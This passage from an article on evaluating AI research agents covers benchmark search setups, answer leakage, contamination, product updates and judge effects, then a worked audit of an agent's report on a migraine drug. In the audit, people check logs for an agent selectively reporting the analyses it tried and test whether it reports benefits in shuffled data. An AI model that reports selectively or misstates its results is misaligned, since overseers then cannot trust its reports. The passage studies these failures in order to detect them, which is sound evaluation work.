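The pages an agent can search are also part of the test. Of the 12 benchmarks that Hwang and colleagues list, eight use live web search for at least some of their material. Live search matches how people use research agents, but a live test cannot be repeated exactly. Pages change or disappear, and search engines reorder their results, so agents tested in June and September effectively take different tests.

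Testing agents on a fixed set of saved pages removes this difference. In BrowseComp-Plus, every agent searches the same documents, so researchers can change the search engine and keep the model, or the reverse, to find out which one is responsible for a result. FutureSearch's Deep Research Bench, which is separate from DeepResearch Bench, uses a system called RetroSearch to give agents stored copies of web pages. The company found that agents did about as well with these copies as on the live web.

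A frozen collection of web pages has its own biases. An agent that thinks of an unusual but sensible search will find nothing if nobody saved the relevant page. A collection with few misleading pages makes the task easier than real research, and evaluators can't use a frozen collection to test whether an agent finds last week's news. Most commercial products also search the web through their own systems, so an outside evaluator usually has to test them live.

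Live tests also become easier if the answers reach the web. Suppose an agent can answer 40% of a benchmark's questions through its own research, and someone posts the answers to a random tenth of all the questions. If the agent finds and copies all of those answers, its score rises to about 46%, though its research is no better. Evaluators can guard against this by filtering the source material out of the search results, as Jung and colleagues and the LongCat team did.

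Filters do not remove what a model learned in training. When Liu and colleagues tested whether agents could rediscover the contributions of 69 papers, they allowed only literature from before the month each paper was submitted. They acknowledge that the models may already have encountered some of the papers, so the test cannot show that agents would make the same discoveries without prior exposure. Raina and colleagues found in early experiments that models had memorised well-known court cases, so they chose cases published from April 2025 onwards. But GPT-5.4's training data runs to the end of August 2025, so about half of the cases could still be in it. Testing an older model would avoid the overlap, but the results would be less informative about current models.

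Commercial products can also change during a study, often without notice. If an evaluator asks all the medical questions in the first week and all the legal ones in the fourth, an update in between will look like a difference between medicine and law. Asking the questions in random order spreads the effect of an update over both subjects. Repeating a few of the first questions at the end can reveal a change if it is larger than the usual variation between runs.

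Scores may also change when a different judge does the grading. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to regrade commercial products' reports from DeepResearch Bench. The share of citations that the cited pages supported fell from 90% to 76% for Perplexity, from 81% to 72% for Gemini and from 78% to 73% for OpenAI, which moved from behind Gemini to slightly ahead. The judge may not account for the whole difference, because some cited pages may have changed since the first grading and the benchmark may have replaced some reports. Scores from different judges or dates therefore don't belong in the same ranking.

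### An audit of one report

Someone who has to rely on a particular report can avoid many of these problems by checking a sample of it by hand. Suppose an agent has written the clinic manager a report on tarovine with 400 checkable claims and an analysis in which the agent pooled data from four trials using code it wrote itself. The manager asks two colleagues to audit the report.

The colleagues number the claims and have a computer pick 50 at random. Choosing suspicious-looking claims instead would probably turn up more faults, but would not show how common faults are. Each claim has only a one-in-eight chance of being picked, so they also check every claim that the report's recommendation depends on, and keep those results separate.

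For each of the 50 claims, annotators first read the cited source and decide whether it supports the claim, and only afterwards look for other evidence on whether the claim is true. They work separately and without seeing a judge's verdicts, then compare their answers and settle any differences.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports the claim | 38 | 2 |
| The source does not support the claim | 7 | 3 |

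Five of the 50 claims are false and ten are unsupported. The seven true but unsupported claims need better citations. The two false claims with supporting sources are harder to deal with, because the sources are wrong and may have misled the agent elsewhere in the report.

Five false claims in a sample of 50 is an error rate of 10%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. The full report could therefore contain about 17 to 85 false claims. Checking more claims would narrow this range, but only slowly.

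| False claims found | Claims checked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0–7% |
| 5 | 50 | 4–21% |
| 20 | 200 | 7–15% |
| 50 | 500 | 8–13% |

A sample of 50 claims is enough to tell a fairly accurate report from a very bad one, but not to choose between two similar agents. If one agent's report had five false claims in 50 and another's had ten, the difference could easily be due to chance.

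The interval also applies only to this report. To estimate the agent's usual error rate, the colleagues would have to sample claims from many reports. Claims from the same report tend to be right or wrong together. If the colleagues took ten claims from each of five reports and the correlation between claims in the same report was 0.2, the 50 claims would give an estimate only as precise as about 18 independent claims would. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* allows for this dependence by resampling whole papers, not single items, when it calculates its margins of error.

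The colleagues can miss false claims too. To estimate how many, the manager could take ten true claims from elsewhere in the report, alter them to make them false, and mix them in with the 50. If the colleagues reject eight of the ten and never reject a true claim, they are catching about 80% of false claims, and the estimated share of false claims in the report rises from 10% to 12.5%. This adjustment is rough because it relies on only ten altered claims.

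Next, the colleagues compare the report's important numbers with the agent's logs. For the claim that tarovine reduced monthly migraine days by 30% across four trials, they look for the run that produced the 30%, check that it measured the right outcome, and count the trials the program loaded. They also count the analyses the agent tried, to check for selective reporting. If a product does not provide its logs or code, they should treat its calculated results as unverified.

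They then give the agent the same request four more times and check whether the new reports contain anything important that the original left out, such as a large fifth trial.

Finally, they give the agent data with nothing to find. Within each trial, they shuffle the labels that show which patients took tarovine and which took the placebo. The patients and their migraines stay the same, but any remaining link between the drug and the outcome is due to chance. They do this 20 times and ask the agent to analyse each shuffled dataset, using the same wording as the original request.

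If the agent reports a benefit in five of the 20, its false-positive rate is about 25%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 47%. Before changing any prescriptions, the clinic manager should then have a statistician test the original data with a method chosen in advance, even if every number in the report matches the logs.
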